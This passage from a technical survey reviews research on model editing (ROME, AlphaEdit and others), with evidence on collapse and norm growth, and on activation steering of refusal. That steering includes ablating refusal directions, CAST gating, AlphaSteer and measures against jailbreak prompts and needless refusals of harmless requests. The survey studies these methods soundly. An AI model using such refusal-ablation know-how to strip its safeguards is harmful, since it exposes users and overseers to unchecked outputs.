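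Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to changes that are larger than necessary and fit the new fact too closely. When they kept only the entries of each update that changed a weight most relative to its original value and set the rest to zero, the side effects fell greatly and more than 94% of the editing performance remained. Much of the damage therefore came from parts of the update that were barely needed to store the new fact.

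### Why could one edit ruin a model?

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single ROME edit could also destroy a model. They edited each CounterFact fact separately and measured perplexity, the exponential of the language-modeling loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

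This happened with 77 facts in GPT-2 XL, 85 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to about 184,000. It also lowered the model's score on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 75% to 52%, which is close to guessing.

Even for GPT-J, only 85 of the facts, about 0.4%, had this effect. But 1,000 facts chosen at random would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that such an edit causes a sudden collapse wherever it comes in a series. Researchers who apply many ROME edits in a row can therefore easily mistake a collapse caused by one edit for gradual damage.

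Yang and colleagues separated the two by comparing the 107 facts that had caused a collapse in at least one model with 107 ordinary facts. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after ROME wrote each set into it, one fact after another. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Measure | Original | After ordinary facts | After hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37.3 | 37.5 | about 10¹¹ |
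| PIQA | 78.5% | 78.0% | 54.0% |
| MMLU, four subjects | 36.9% | 36.8% | 25.4% |
| LAMBADA | 68.1% | 67.3% | 0% |

Of the four methods tested, only ROME could cause a collapse with a single edit, yet it did the least damage to Llama 2 on ordinary facts. MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change, ruined the model with either set of facts, as did a form of fine-tuning that limits how far the weights can move.

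*The Fall of ROME: Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, traced most of the single-edit collapses to ROME's code. The denominator of Λ should contain the same key twice, which guarantees that it is positive. The official code instead combined the averaged key with the key for the subject with no text before it. If those keys are nearly orthogonal after the correction by C⁻¹, the code divides by a number close to zero and makes an enormous change to the weights.

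In GPT-2 XL, the denominator of the update averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for facts that caused a collapse. The numerator was roughly twice as large for the facts that caused a collapse, so the whole update was about 500 times as large.

Nearly all the hard facts for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can't attend to any other token, and its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Llama models avoid this problem because their software inserts a special token before the text. When the researchers removed that token, the Llama models collapsed too. The 21 hard facts for Llama 2 had subjects that ended in a period, and the researchers didn't find out why those caused trouble.

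Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse. GPT-2 XL's highest perplexity on the hard facts fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 before editing. But only 5% of these edits worked, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. Placing random text before the test prompts raised the success rate to 100%, although only 17% of the edits carried over to paraphrases.

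A model can collapse after a single tiny, targeted edit because the calculation behind the edit went wrong, so the collapse reveals very little about how models store facts. The second paper doesn't explain the gradual damage from long series of edits, which it leaves to future work.

### How does the damage build up?

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested edited models on knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning, reading and safety. Most methods preserved Llama 2 7B's abilities when they made fewer than 20 edits. With more edits, some methods caused rapid losses, while others still did little harm after hundreds. After 10,000 edits, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

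The paper doesn't reliably show which methods are safest, because it lists MEND both among the methods that quickly damage a model and among the two that best preserve it. In the *Butterfly Effect* experiments, MEND ruined the same model within 107 edits. Li and colleagues note that results depend on each method's settings, which may explain why the two papers differ but not why the first contradicts itself.

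Li and colleagues also found that editing reduced all the abilities they tested by roughly similar amounts. This suggests that repeated editing disrupts the whole model instead of mainly harming abilities related to the edited facts. By contrast, refusal ablation changed social behavior far more than reasoning in the experiments by Siu and colleagues.

Safety scores also fell after a few dozen edits, but with many methods they had improved again by 100 edits. Li and colleagues suspect that this improvement isn't meaningful because the models were so badly disrupted by then. The early drop is only weak evidence that editing facts affects refusal in particular, since other abilities were falling too.

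Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, offer an explanation for the gradual damage based on interference between stored facts. After n edits, the output for an unrelated fact has moved by

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

Here δᵢ is the intended change in edit i, and pᵢ is the fraction of it that reaches the unrelated fact. The total is guaranteed to be zero only if the edited keys don't overlap with the unrelated fact's key.

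Hu and colleagues measured these fractions in six model families and found overlap in every layer they examined. Most values were close to zero, a few were much larger, and larger models had less overlap. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail.

The derivation is sound for a single weight matrix, but the conclusion is too strong. Some overlap is inevitable in a crowded layer, so measuring its size is more informative than showing that it occurs everywhere.

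How quickly small overlaps add up also matters. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated fact 1% as far as a typical edit moves its target. If every movement were in the same direction, 100 edits would move the fact as far as editing it deliberately. If the movements were equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel, and it would take about 10,000 edits to move the fact that far. Hu and colleagues say that interference grows linearly, as in the first case, but they found that the overlaps average about zero, which fits the second case better. Interference could still grow faster if later edits were larger than earlier ones.

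### Can an edit avoid the facts it should preserve?

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent interference by restricting where an edit can go. They collect the keys of facts they want to preserve in a matrix K₀ and multiply each update Δ by a matrix P that removes every component along those keys. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

An edit of any size then has no effect on the preserved facts. The space left for new facts is called the null space of K₀.

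The guarantee covers only keys in K₀ and combinations of them. In the earlier example, preserving only the second key would produce the update that left the second fact unchanged and moved the third by 7.5 units. Fang and colleagues reduce this risk by using 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. But the keys of so many facts leave almost no directions completely unused, so the method also treats barely used directions as free, which makes the protection approximate in practice.

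AlphaEdit still worked much better than earlier methods. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that writes many facts at once across several layers. AlphaEdit also preserved performance on six general tests through 3,000 edits, while models edited with the older methods scored close to zero by 2,000. But with AlphaEdit, the model's accuracy on similar subjects in CounterFact fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the method still disturbed many facts that the edits should not have changed.

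Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of these results and then continued to 10,000 edits. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its performance on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Suresh and Hariharan suggest the edits may have used up the available null space.

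That explanation doesn't fit GPT-J well. Its success rate on edited facts fell from 99.8% after 2,000 edits to 48% after 5,000, then recovered to 98% after 10,000. A model that had run out of space shouldn't recover after more edits, though Suresh and Hariharan don't rule out a measurement error. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even when their other scores matched the original paper's, and the two researchers couldn't tell whether the editing or the published code was the cause.

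*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down earlier, after 2,000 edits to the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Writing the facts together in a batch preserved general abilities better than writing them in sequence. The facts overlap by the same amount either way, so overlap alone can't determine the damage. A batch method can compute one change that suits all the new facts, whereas a sequential method has to correct for earlier edits.

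### Do the weights grow too large?

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) found that long series of edits greatly increase the norm of the edited weight matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). In Llama 3 8B, the norm grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit.

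The ROME formula shows how this can happen. If we leave out C, one edit changes the squared norm by

(|v*|² − |Wk*|²) / |k*|²

where the bars denote a vector's length. If the key has length 1 and the edit replaces a value of length 3 with one of length 5, the squared norm rises by 25 − 9 = 16. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. A larger matrix also tends to produce longer outputs, so if each new value has to be longer still, the growth compounds. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts exponential growth for this kind of editing and finds it in experiments.

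Gupta and colleagues argue that larger matrices help edits succeed by giving the edited layers more influence. If a few layers write much longer vectors than before, those vectors outweigh what the other layers write, much as a large activation addition does. However, *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that activations became shorter on average after editing, even though the edited matrices grew. So the extra influence may not be the full explanation, or it may depend on the model and where researchers measure the activations.

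There is better evidence that oversized edits cause some of the damage. An unedited Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer to factual prompts an average probability of 49%. The three editing methods that Gupta and colleagues tested raised the probability of edited facts to between 75% and 99%. When they stopped the optimization as soon as the new answer became the most likely one, models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit lost their general abilities later. When they also limited the growth of the norm, models kept their original performance on six tests through 10,000 edits.

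Norm growth can't explain every collapse, though. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduces MOSE, which multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix. This acts like a rotation and leaves the norm unchanged. MOSE preserved general abilities in that paper's tests. But in *ManiEdit* (2026), which proposes a rival method, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on three language tests was close to zero after 500 MOSE edits based on free-form text.

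The directions that an edit changes may matter as much as its size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues link general abilities to the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026). Repeated edits gradually disrupted those directions as the models' performance fell, and protecting the directions substantially preserved general abilities for up to 20,000 edits.

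Adding knowledge doesn't have to cause this kind of damage. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on stories that put the new facts in context and found no loss on MMLU. Earlier edits faded only modestly over five rounds. So the collapse of heavily edited models is better evidence about particular editing methods than about a limit on how much a model can learn.

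### Can the usual tests detect the damage?

Researchers usually check whether an edit worked, whether it carries over to paraphrases and whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that common ways of running the first check exaggerate success. Reported success rates were around 96%, but when the researchers used six methods to try to correct Llama 2's wrong answers and then had the edited models answer normally, the average was 38.5%. After 1,000 edits in sequence, success fell to about 10%.

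One cause was teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each new one. Suppose the new answer is "Horacio Coppola". If the model gets the first name wrong, the test still supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts the surname, so the first mistake can't lead to others. Many tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid the false statements that some edited models made after answering correctly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) is among the newer papers that let the model generate its own answer as a main test.

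Exaggerated success rates also distort comparisons of side effects, because a method that barely changes the model will seem safe. In the *Butterfly Effect* experiments, MEMIT was one of the few methods that didn't make GPT-2 XL collapse on the hard facts, but only 23 of its 107 edits to that model worked.

Checking a few unrelated answers after an edit can miss severe damage. Yang and colleagues report that a collapsed GPT-2 XL, with a perplexity above 6,000, got a perfect score on this check, while a healthy edited model got zero. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found the same problem in longer series of edits: after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method scored no better than guessing on MMLU, while their results on the usual editing tests still looked fine.

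MMLU can miss damage too. Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B passages that contradicted facts it could recall and measured how strongly it favored its own answer over the passage's. This preference normally varies from fact to fact. After 1,000 edits made by cautious fine-tuning, the variation across unedited facts had shrunk by 36%, meaning the model had become less selective about which passages it followed. Its MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places. Refusal ablation could have a similar effect without changing MMLU scores, and the same test would detect it.

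### How far does the comparison with ablation hold?

When researchers make ablation permanent, they change each matrix that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Removing the direction r from W is also a rank-one change, since it subtracts the column r multiplied by the row rᵀW. It changes the output for a key k by −r(r·Wk), while ROME changes it by Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k). Each change is a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so either edit can disturb unrelated inputs for which that number isn't zero.

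A ROME edit affects inputs whose keys resemble the edited subject's, regardless of the layer's original output, while ablation affects any input for which the layer's output would have had a component along r, the removed direction. A ROME edit also changes only one matrix, but ablation usually changes matrices throughout the model. Ablation can therefore affect far more of a model's behavior, even though the change to each matrix is equally simple.

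Unlike ordinary ablation, ROME also corrects for correlations between neurons. LEACE, the concept-erasure method, makes a similar correction for activations. The editing results suggest that this kind of correction helps only as far as the data used to compute it are representative, since an edit can leave the keys in a sample undisturbed and still affect others.

Ablation and ROME also differ in how large a change they can make. Ablation can't remove more of a direction than the layer was going to write, and removing the same direction again does nothing. ROME has no such limit, because the new value it writes can be much longer than the old one, a small denominator in its update formula can magnify the change, and each further edit adds to the last. In these respects, a long series of edits is more like strengthening a feature than removing one.

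The fairest comparison with a single ablation is therefore a single edit or a short series of ordinary edits. The 107 ordinary ROME edits lowered Llama 2's scores by less than a point on the three tests in the table, similar to the small losses Arditi and colleagues found after refusal ablation. Researchers would have to delete thousands of different directions to do as much damage as thousands of edits. For example, deleting 2,048 random directions from a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions would remove about half of a typical feature's strength.

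## Can the side effects be avoided?

Researchers can avoid many of the side effects of steering, but nobody has shown that a method avoids them on every kind of input. The more selective methods do well on prompts like those used to build them, but later tests found damage on other kinds of prompt, such as mathematics problems. A low average KL divergence on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out such damage.

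### Removing only the needless refusals

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill the lights. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to remove these refusals without weakening the justified ones. They used difference-in-means to compute one direction from harmful requests and another from harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, comparing each set with ordinary harmless requests.

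Ablating the second direction as it stood made Llama 2 7B answer the harmless requests, but it also removed many refusals of harmful ones, because the two directions overlapped. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap first:

w′ = w − r(r·w)

Here r is the direction for justified refusals and w is the direction for needless refusals. The result, w′, is orthogonal to r. It was scaled to length one and then ablated.

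Suppose r is (1, 0) and w is (0.8, 0.6), so w′ points along (0, 1). Suppose the model refuses whenever an activation's two coordinates add up to more than 3.

| Request | Original activation | After ablating w | After ablating w′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (5, 1), refused | (1.3, −1.8), answered | (5, 0), refused |
| How to kill the lights | (1, 5), refused | (−2.0, 2.7), answered | (1, 0), answered |
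| How to cut the heads off fish | (4, 2), refused | (0.5, −0.6), answered | (4, 0), refused |

As the last row shows, the method leaves in place whatever harmless requests have in common with harmful ones, so the model still refuses harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. After the edit, Llama 2 7B still refused a genuine question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, calling it unsafe and unhygienic. Subtracting only part of the overlap made the model answer, but it also weakened refusals of harmful requests. Those refusals weakened least in Llama 2 13B, where the two directions seem to have been well separated from the start.

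The next table shows the main results of full subtraction. The second and third columns give the percentage of dangerous-sounding but harmless requests that each model answered, and the last two give the change in test scores, in points.

| Model | Answered before | Answered after | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 | 74.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 | 47.6 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
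| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 | 65.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 | 26.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 | 30.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe every change in general ability as smaller than one point, which is true except for Llama 3's ARC score. The models still refused at least 93.9% of harmful requests. Refusals fell most in Llama 2 7B, which complied with about five more of 128 harmful requests than before. That increase is small enough that it could be due to chance, but compliance rose in six of the ten comparisons (five models on two sets of harmful requests) and fell in only two, so the method may make models slightly less safe.

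The harmless requests in the table came from the same collection as the ones used to compute w. On another collection, OKTest, the gains were much smaller, and two of the five models answered slightly fewer requests than before.

### Why did the test scores barely change?

Subtracting the overlap protects justified refusals, but it probably isn't why the general scores changed so little. Arditi and colleagues ablated the whole refusal direction and found similarly small changes on MMLU and ARC.

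Wang and colleagues credit the limited side effects to screening candidate directions by KL divergence, as Arditi and colleagues also did. When Siu and colleagues switched off a similar filter, steering had a stronger effect on refusal and hallucination, but the side effects (their entanglement measure) often more than doubled. This makes the explanation plausible, although the two experiments used different models and directions.

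Removing something instead of adding it also helps limit side effects. When Wang and colleagues combined the ablation with adding r, to make Llama 2 7B safer, its scores on MMLU and ARC fell and its predictions of ordinary text got worse. But one TruthfulQA measure rose from 45.3 to 64.6. After reading the answers, they concluded that the model was declining more questions, which TruthfulQA rewards. This supports the suspicion that part of the TruthfulQA loss after refusal ablation comes from models declining fewer questions, not from lost knowledge.

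Written instructions can also have side effects. Adding Llama 2's default safety instructions to the prompt lowered the five models' ARC scores by 0.9 to 8.4 points, and in each model the drop was larger than the ablation caused.

All ten scores in the table fell. No single drop is large enough to rule out chance, but together they suggest a small real loss of ability. MMLU and ARC are also multiple-choice tests, so they don't measure social behavior or long reasoning, which refusal ablation has damaged most. Making w′ orthogonal to r doesn't make the two independent, since a later layer can read one and write to the other.

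### Steering only when the prompt calls for it

Ablation and addition normally act on every prompt. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a gate, which checks the prompt first. Their method, CAST, changes an activation x to

x′ = x + gαv

where v is a direction that causes refusal, α is the strength, and g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The gate compares the activation with a second direction, c, which represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful ones. It computes the cosine between the activation and its component along c, and opens if the result is on the chosen side of a threshold.

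For example, let c be (1, 0) and let the gate open when the activation's cosine with c is above 0.3. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 and a component of 3 along c, so its cosine is 0.6 and the gate opens. The activation (1, 7) has a cosine of 0.14, so the gate stays closed and the activation doesn't change.

The method guarantees no side effects on prompts that leave the gate closed, which no choice of direction can do. Once the gate opens, it gives no protection, because the full change applies for the rest of the reply. The method's selectivity therefore depends entirely on which prompts open the gate.

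In the original tests, the gate worked well. CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. It raised refusals of harmless requests by 2.2 percentage points for Qwen 1.5 and 0.8 for OLMo. However, the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and Lee and colleagues had calibrated the gate on other requests from the same collection.

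### When the gate opens on the wrong prompts

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on mathematics. All three models scored zero on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B solved 81% of the GSM8K problems and Qwen2.5-7B solved 96%. The researchers attribute the zero scores to CAST's gate, which apparently classed the problems as malicious and made the models refuse.

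A gate trained only to distinguish harmful requests from everyday instructions could classify a mathematics problem as either, since it resembles neither. XSTest, the usual test for needless refusals, would not have revealed the failure, because the same three models complied with its safe questions only 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points less often with CAST than without it.

The outcome also depends on how researchers set up the gate. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) also applied CAST to Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. CAST therefore isn't inherently safe or severely damaging for this model, so anyone using it needs to test their own gate on the kinds of prompts they expect.

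Siu and colleagues compared gating with the KL filter. When they weakened refusal without either safeguard, side effects were large. Using a gate instead of the filter reduced them to nearly the level seen with the filter, with no loss in the intended effect. For hallucination, the gated version was usually the most effective and added only minor side effects.

Gating did poorly when Siu and colleagues steered against bias. The gate opened too often because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used for calibration. Even when the gate worked properly, steering Llama-3.1-8B against contradicting a given text still weakened its refusals, made it agree more with toxic statements and worsened its moral judgment. They didn't report a version with both the gate and the filter, an obvious combination to try.

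Ding and colleagues got the best result with a gate. They strengthened refusal in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by changing sparse autoencoder features. The table shows percentages for their method with and without the gate. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the last row is their measure of unintended changes in the model's output.

| Measure | Original | Steering every prompt | Steering with a gate |
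|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests refused | 3.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| GPQA | 40.0 | 35.1 | 40.0 |
| Unintended changes | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.1 |

The gate removed nearly all the measured damage and lowered refusal by only one point. One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues calibrated it with general prompts as well as harmless requests as examples that should keep the gate closed, and set the threshold to limit how often such prompts could open it. They tested only small models, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

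### A change that vanishes on harmless prompts

A gate is either open or closed, so a single mistake exposes a prompt to the full change. Sheng and colleagues replaced it with a change whose size depends smoothly on the activation:

x′ = x + λΔPx

The matrix P removes whatever the activation has in common with a sample of harmless activations. Another matrix, Δ, turns the remainder into a push toward refusal, and λ sets the strength. If nothing remains, the activation doesn't change.

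P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space of the sample, which is the set of vectors orthogonal to every activation in the sample. Suppose activations have three coordinates and the sample consists of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). These two vectors span the plane of the first two coordinates, so the null space contains only multiples of (0, 0, 1). P therefore keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero.

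If harmful requests typically have a third coordinate of 4 and λ is 1, Δ can be chosen to add one quarter of the refusal vector for each unit of that coordinate.

| Prompt | Activation | Share of the refusal vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the sample | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful | (2, 1, 4) | 1 |
| Harmless, not in the sample | (1, 2, 2) | 1/2 |
| Harmful, resembling the sample | (2, 2, 0) | 0 |

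The guarantee covers only the sample and combinations of what is in it, as with the fact-editing method AlphaEdit. If medical questions use a direction that nothing in the sample uses, the method may push the model toward refusing them. Increasing λ also strengthens that push.

AlphaSteer protects even the sampled prompts only approximately because, like AlphaEdit, it treats barely used directions as unused. Sheng and colleagues also take each sampled activation from the last token of a prompt, so the constraint doesn't directly cover the tokens the model generates afterwards.

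In the AlphaSteer paper's own tests, the method made three models refuse far more jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests written to get around a model's safety training. The models' average scores on four tests of usefulness changed little, going from 67.1 to 67.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 77.6 to 75.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.8 to 62.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt instead lowered the averages to 29.1, 19.7 and 2.4.

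Every score Sheng and colleagues report on GSM8K and MATH is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 problems per test. With so few problems, a difference between two mid-range scores would have to be roughly 11 to 14 points to be statistically significant. The results rule out a collapse like the one with CAST, but not a moderate loss. The researchers also say they don't know how well the method works on large reasoning models.

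### Do the results hold up in other tests?

Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer, CAST and two other methods on four models. They started from 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, another model wrote ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. The unsteered models answered at least 97% of these prompts. The table shows how many points each score changed after steering.

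| Model | AlphaSteer, MMLU | AlphaSteer, similar prompts answered | CAST, MMLU | CAST, similar prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −4.9 | −4.4 | −3.4 | −16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −10.3 | −3.4 | −1.2 | −7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.5 | −23.3 | −0.1 | −26.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −10.2 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −22.0 |

CAST and AlphaSteer were both more selective than adding a refusal vector to every prompt, which lowered scores by 6 to 22 points on MMLU and 32 to 70 points on the similar prompts. But neither was harmless, and in all four models CAST did less damage than AlphaSteer on MMLU but more on the similar prompts.

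Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both papers tested with AlphaSteer. Sheng and colleagues found that AlphaSteer lowered the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered by 1.2 points, while Canesse and colleagues found a loss of 23.3 points on their similar prompts. Most of that larger loss came from prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, and little came from prompts that shared its words. XSTest mainly uses alarming words in harmless questions, so it may have tested the kind of resemblance that AlphaSteer handles well.

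The large MMLU losses are harder to explain. Sheng and colleagues didn't report MMLU. Canesse and colleagues chose the strength of each method themselves and put five worked examples before each question, and prompts in that format may lie outside the harmless sample. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also reports MMLU losses with AlphaSteer, worst in Qwen2.5-7B. That paper proposes a competing method, which sets the strength separately for each token, and finds a better trade-off with it in three models.

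### Why a low KL divergence isn't enough

Filtering by KL divergence clearly helps, as the comparison by Siu and colleagues shows, but it can't guarantee that a change has no side effects. Weakening refusal changed social behavior considerably even with their filter.

One reason is that a direction absent from the test prompts contributes nothing to the average, no matter how much the model relies on it elsewhere.

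The average can also hide a large change on a few prompts. Suppose two tokens share all the probability, and the first token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 on 2% of prompts and stays the same on the rest. The divergence on the affected prompts is about 0.79, but the average over all prompts is 0.016.

Even on a single prompt, a small divergence can reverse the answer. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" a probability of 0.45, and steering swaps them. The divergence is

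0.55 × log(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.020

If the model always writes the more likely token, its answer changes from "Yes" to "No". A fall in the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a larger divergence, 0.051, but a user wouldn't notice it because the answer stays the same.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the model's first-choice token changed in 802 altered copies of 19 models. Most of the copies were compressed, and none were steered. The share of first choices that changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, because a small disturbance narrows the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, while the divergence depends on the square of that size. Making the disturbance ten times smaller therefore cuts the divergence by a factor of 100 but the changed choices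 by a factor of only about 10.

The conversion from divergence to changed first choices varied fourfold between models and kinds of text. An average divergence of 0.01 implies that between 1.3% and 5.7% of first choices change, or about 3 to 11 tokens in a 200-token reply. Another statistic, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which is 0.10 in the "Yes" and "No" example. It was typically within a few percent of the share of changed choices, so it needed almost no conversion.

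Neither statistic shows whether the changes do harm. Felicio compared two ways of compressing Gemma-3-4B. Both had a divergence of 0.10 on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of choices, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

KL divergence is more reliable for ranking changes to the same model on the same text. Felicio found that it put only 0.2% of these pairs in the wrong order by number of changed choices, compared with 10.8% across different models and texts. Researchers can therefore reasonably use it to choose between candidate directions, as long as they test the one they choose in other ways. Felicio also warns that the relationship may not hold for other kinds of change, such as fine-tuning. Steering pushes activations along one chosen direction, so it needs its own measurements.

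### What would an adequate evaluation include?

An evaluation should include harmless prompts that closely resemble the ones the method is supposed to affect. Canesse and colleagues set a good example by scoring these separately from harmful prompts. A method that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts and zero on the harmless ones. However, they count a harmless prompt as preserved whenever the model doesn't refuse it, so evaluators should also check whether the answer is correct and coherent.

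They should also test prompts unlike anything in the calibration data, such as mathematics, code, long documents and other languages. For each kind, they can record how often the gate opens or how large a vector the method adds. This doesn't require grading any answers, and it would have immediately exposed CAST's failure on mathematics.

Even on the right tests, total scores don't show how many individual answers changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed models in ways that changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Most changes came where the model's top two options were close. The options tended to be closer when the model was wrong, so wrong answers changed more often. In Llama 2 70B, one form of compression changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

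On 100 questions of which the model originally got 60 right, those rates would turn 3 right answers into wrong ones and change about 5 wrong answers. If a third of the changed wrong answers became right, the score would fall by only about 1 point. Counting the answers that became wrong separately from those that became right shows changes that partly cancel out in the score. If the model chooses its words at random, evaluators also need to run the unmodified model twice to see how many answers change without steering.

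A fair comparison also requires that the methods change refusal by the same amount, since a method that barely changes it will usually appear to have few side effects. Every method best preserves the model's behavior on the data used to calibrate it, so the most convincing test uses prompts that someone else chooses after the designers have fixed all the settings.
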